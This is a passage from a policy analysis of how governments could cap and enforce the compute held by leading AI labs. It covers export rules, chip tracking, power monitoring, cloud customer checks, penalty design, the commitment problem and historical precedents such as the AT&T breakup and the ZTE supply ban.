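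The department controls who may receive chips in the Emirates but not how many. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on 10 July. Advanced chips still need a licence unless they go to a government agency or an approved company. The approved companies are G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American firms with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic isn't on the list but can apply.

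The department kept some control over these recipients. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or successfully reapply. Approval also doesn't override the separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. But withdrawing the chips would now cause diplomatic harm, since the Emirates play a growing part in Washington's strategy towards Iran, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

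A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to limiting how much compute a particular customer can use. It requires a licence for chips going into any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also applies if an owner starts serving such customers later.

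If the rule applied to any lab above its ceiling instead of to Chinese companies, it would limit a leader's foreign compute in the same way. At present it favours American companies. The department also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

Export law is weaker once chips are running. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May did not require law-abiding data centre operators to stop using chips they had already installed. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat concerns their next chips, but it is still serious because hardware loses half its value in under three years at the depreciation rate used in the growth model.

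On 20 November, President Trump said American companies may build data centres abroad, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", as Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*. He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. Four months earlier, his administration had made it easier for eight American companies to build in the Emirates. Such a tax would make it more expensive to avoid a domestic ceiling by building abroad, but Trump wants to bring construction to the United States rather than reduce it.

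### Counting and locating chips

A government has to know where the chips are before it can enforce a ceiling. A registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale, move and retirement. Inspectors could then check a sample of entries against the machines in a building. The United States doesn't appear to have such a registry for AI chips.

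A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other machine has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't send it faster than light to make the chip seem closer. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. The check doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what for.

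The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says working prototypes already exist on H100s. In Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, independent experts also said the technology was available. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether tracking can run securely on millions of chips.

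The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act. In July 2026 it was expected to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), and lawmakers were still negotiating in mid-November. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and would let it choose among location signals, inspections and other methods.

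Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections would give owners time to move smuggled chips before inspectors came. That is a reasonable worry about a few crates of chips, but a lab couldn't empty a gigawatt data centre overnight. A larger gap, for restraining an American leader, is that the bill covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It also wouldn't give the government a way to switch chips off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft avoided mandatory kill switches and put off decisions about slowing chips down remotely.

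### Watching electricity and cloud customers

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. A lab under a ceiling of 300 units, each worth $1 billion, would need another $30 billion of hardware and buildings to secretly exceed it by 10%, and these would draw nearly 800 megawatts. The electricity company would know, and satellite images could show the construction and the cooling equipment. A lab could generate its own power, but it would need gas pipelines or fuel deliveries. Power monitoring is much less useful against small sites. Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100s undeclared, and these draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as nine American homes.

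Power use also gives a rough idea of what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When chips serve customers, their power use follows demand, which varies with the time of day. A lab could disguise a training run by giving some chips pointless work, though this would waste electricity and computing time.

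Rented compute is easier to hide from a regulator because no single supplier sees all of it. Each of Anthropic's suppliers might truthfully say that it provided no more compute than a ceiling allowed, even if the combined total exceeded the ceiling. "Know your customer" rules would make cloud companies verify who is renting and report large users, much as banks do with account holders. The regulator could then add up a company's use across suppliers.

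American proposals for such rules have mostly concerned foreigners. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up customer identification programmes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. It doesn't appear to have made the proposal a final rule. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to pass a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled chips. The department did not treat cloud services as exports at the time, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and was still pending in late June.

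A listed company would also find it hard to hide this much spending from its investors. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its largest compute contracts, and leaving out tens of billions of dollars in spending would risk securities fraud charges. An American leader is therefore more likely to argue about what counts toward the limit, such as whether it includes compute used by a partner, than to hide a data centre.

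### What breaking a limit would cost

A leader might also exceed the ceiling openly and pay the penalty. In the growth model's worked case, each unit earns $0.70 billion a year after running costs and loses $0.25 billion in value, so an extra unit adds $0.45 billion a year. If the ceiling were 300 units and the fine were $10 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act for defying an emergency order, the company would owe $3.65 billion a year. About eight extra units would cover that, and a company growing at the model's rate would add them in three weeks. The fine would not increase as the company added more units, so its profit from exceeding the ceiling would keep growing.

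A fine set as a share of revenue doesn't weaken in this way, but it has to be high. If a regulator fined the company 3% of its revenue every year, the company would still gain from exceeding the ceiling by more than about 7%. To stop it from running twice the permitted compute, the fine would have to be at least 22.5% of revenue every year, and higher if the company might escape it.

| Penalty | Cost to a leader at 300 units | As the leader grows |
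|---|---|---|
| Fine of $10 million a day | $3.65 billion a year | Matters less and less |
| Yearly fine of 3% of revenue | $9 billion a year | Keeps pace with revenue |
| Damages for breaking a contract | Whatever loss the other side can prove | Depends on the court |
| Court order | Escalating fines, perhaps jail for executives | Keeps its force but may take years to obtain |
| No new chips | Half its expected compute after one year | Grows with the company |
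| No electricity | All output from the site at once | Grows with the company |

Damages are a weak remedy against a company that breaks a public limit, because there may be no single person who lost a measurable sum. Even where a contract names someone who should be paid, as a windfall clause does, a court may refuse to include profits that seemed remote when it calculates damages.

Cutting off the supply of chips hurts a company of any size. Without new chips, a leader's compute shrinks at a continuous rate of 25% a year instead of growing at 45%. After a year, the leader has half the compute it would otherwise have had, whether it started with 100 units or 10,000. A larger company also needs more replacement chips.

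The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows that a supply ban can hurt a company more than a fine and force it to accept new terms, but may not last. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion for selling American technology to Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and in April 2018 banned American companies from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. But President Trump soon asked the department to help the company, and by July the department had lifted the ban in return for another $1 billion, $400 million in escrow and new management.

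The Commerce Department can fine a company that breaks American export law or ban it from receiving American exports. Compute Law Blog gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 per violation, but the law allows a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is more. An illegal $1 billion chip sale could therefore bring a fine of up to $2 billion.

A government would have to set the supply limit, because the suppliers earn too much from the leader to cut it off voluntarily. The limit would also have to be tight. In January 2026 the Commerce Department capped shipments of certain chips to China at half of each chip's American sales. Lawfare calculates that this still allows nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The cap also rises with American sales.

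### Promises that become expensive

A company gives up little by accepting a strict limit early, because the limit doesn't affect it yet. A company with 100 units is more than two years away from a ceiling of 300. By the end of the fifth year in the worked case, obeying the same ceiling means giving up about 650 units, worth $650 billion. The company then has far more reason to ask for a change, and far more money to offer for it. Economists call this a commitment problem. The promise lasts only if someone who benefits from it can refuse to let the company go back on it.

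| Limit | What happened | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on returns | Removed in October 2025 | The non-profit's board, and the attorneys general in court |
| Microsoft's compute thresholds | Absent from the April 2026 terms | Only Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Anthropic's promise to pause alone | Dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic's own board |
| Order to report large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 | Nobody outside the White House |
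| AI Diffusion Rule | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 | Nobody outside the executive branch, unless Congress acted |

Only OpenAI's cap had outside officials overseeing it, and they used their position to win concessions rather than keep the cap. In the other cases, the people who could have refused the change either wanted it themselves or answered to people who did.

A statute is harder to undo, because the House, the Senate and usually the president must agree to repeal it. But a president can decline to enforce it. Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 2025 or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then put off enforcement for a year while he arranged a sale.

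A treaty would give another government a reason to object, since that government would be restraining its own labs in return. A company could also place shares with an independent body that would keep them if the company broke its promise. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and its value would rise with the company's. Losing the shares would cost the owners money but leave the company with all its chips, so the arrangement would work only if the owners could control the managers.

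### Lobbying and government dependence

AI companies' political spending is growing but is still small compared with their other spending. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic, which takes in $125 million about every 16 hours, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group on the other side. A leader facing a $650 billion loss could easily spend a hundred times these sums.

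Money doesn't guarantee the result, however. In November 2026, anger over data centres and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who had promised to clamp down on the centres, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). But much of that anger concerns bills, land and secrecy. Later that month the Senate approved a bill that would make data centres pay for their own energy and grid upgrades, and speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. A rich lab might gain from paying those costs in return for faster permits.

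Government contracts give the state little financial leverage over the leader. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now earns that much in about a day. The government may depend on the labs more than they depend on the government, since soldiers and intelligence officers who rely on a model would object to a limit that made the model weaker.

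That dependence didn't stop the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic in 2026 for refusing to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the government wanted fewer restrictions on military AI, so the dispute doesn't show that officials would accept slower progress. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing rapidly despite the blacklisting.

### When governments made large companies comply

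The American telephone company AT&T was also large, politically powerful and important to national defence. It had about a million employees when the Justice Department sued to break it up in November 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the department to drop the case because the military relied on AT&T's network. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, refused, and Judge Harold Greene declined to dismiss the case. AT&T settled in January 1982 and two years later gave up its local telephone companies, which held most of its assets.

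Several things made this possible. AT&T couldn't move its wires and exchanges abroad, and regulators had studied its accounts for decades. A long trial had gone badly for the company, and the judge had to approve any settlement. The settlement also gave AT&T something it wanted, which was release from a 1956 agreement that had kept it out of the computer business. But the process took just over nine years, and a lab whose compute doubled every 18 months would have nearly 70 times as much compute after that long.

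During the Second World War, the American government acted much faster. Congress introduced an excess-profits tax in 1940 and had raised the top rate to 95% by 1944. Companies paid because the war had public support, the government was their largest customer, and they expected Congress to end the tax after the war. Congress ended it from the start of 1946. Companies still expanded under the tax. Congress wanted more production, so it let them write off new war factories over five years, much faster than usual.

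During the Second World War, the US government controlled what companies could make and which materials they could get. It stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and the country's largest manufacturers obeyed within weeks. They could not have carried on for long without steel and rubber, and they received military orders to replace the lost sales. An AI lab told to stop expanding would probably get nothing to replace its lost sales, so it would have more reason to resist.

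Some of these powers survive in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president decide who gets scarce materials when national defence requires it. A president could try to use the act to ration AI chips among American labs. The leading lab would almost certainly challenge this in court, where the government would have to explain why national defence required the lab to have fewer chips.
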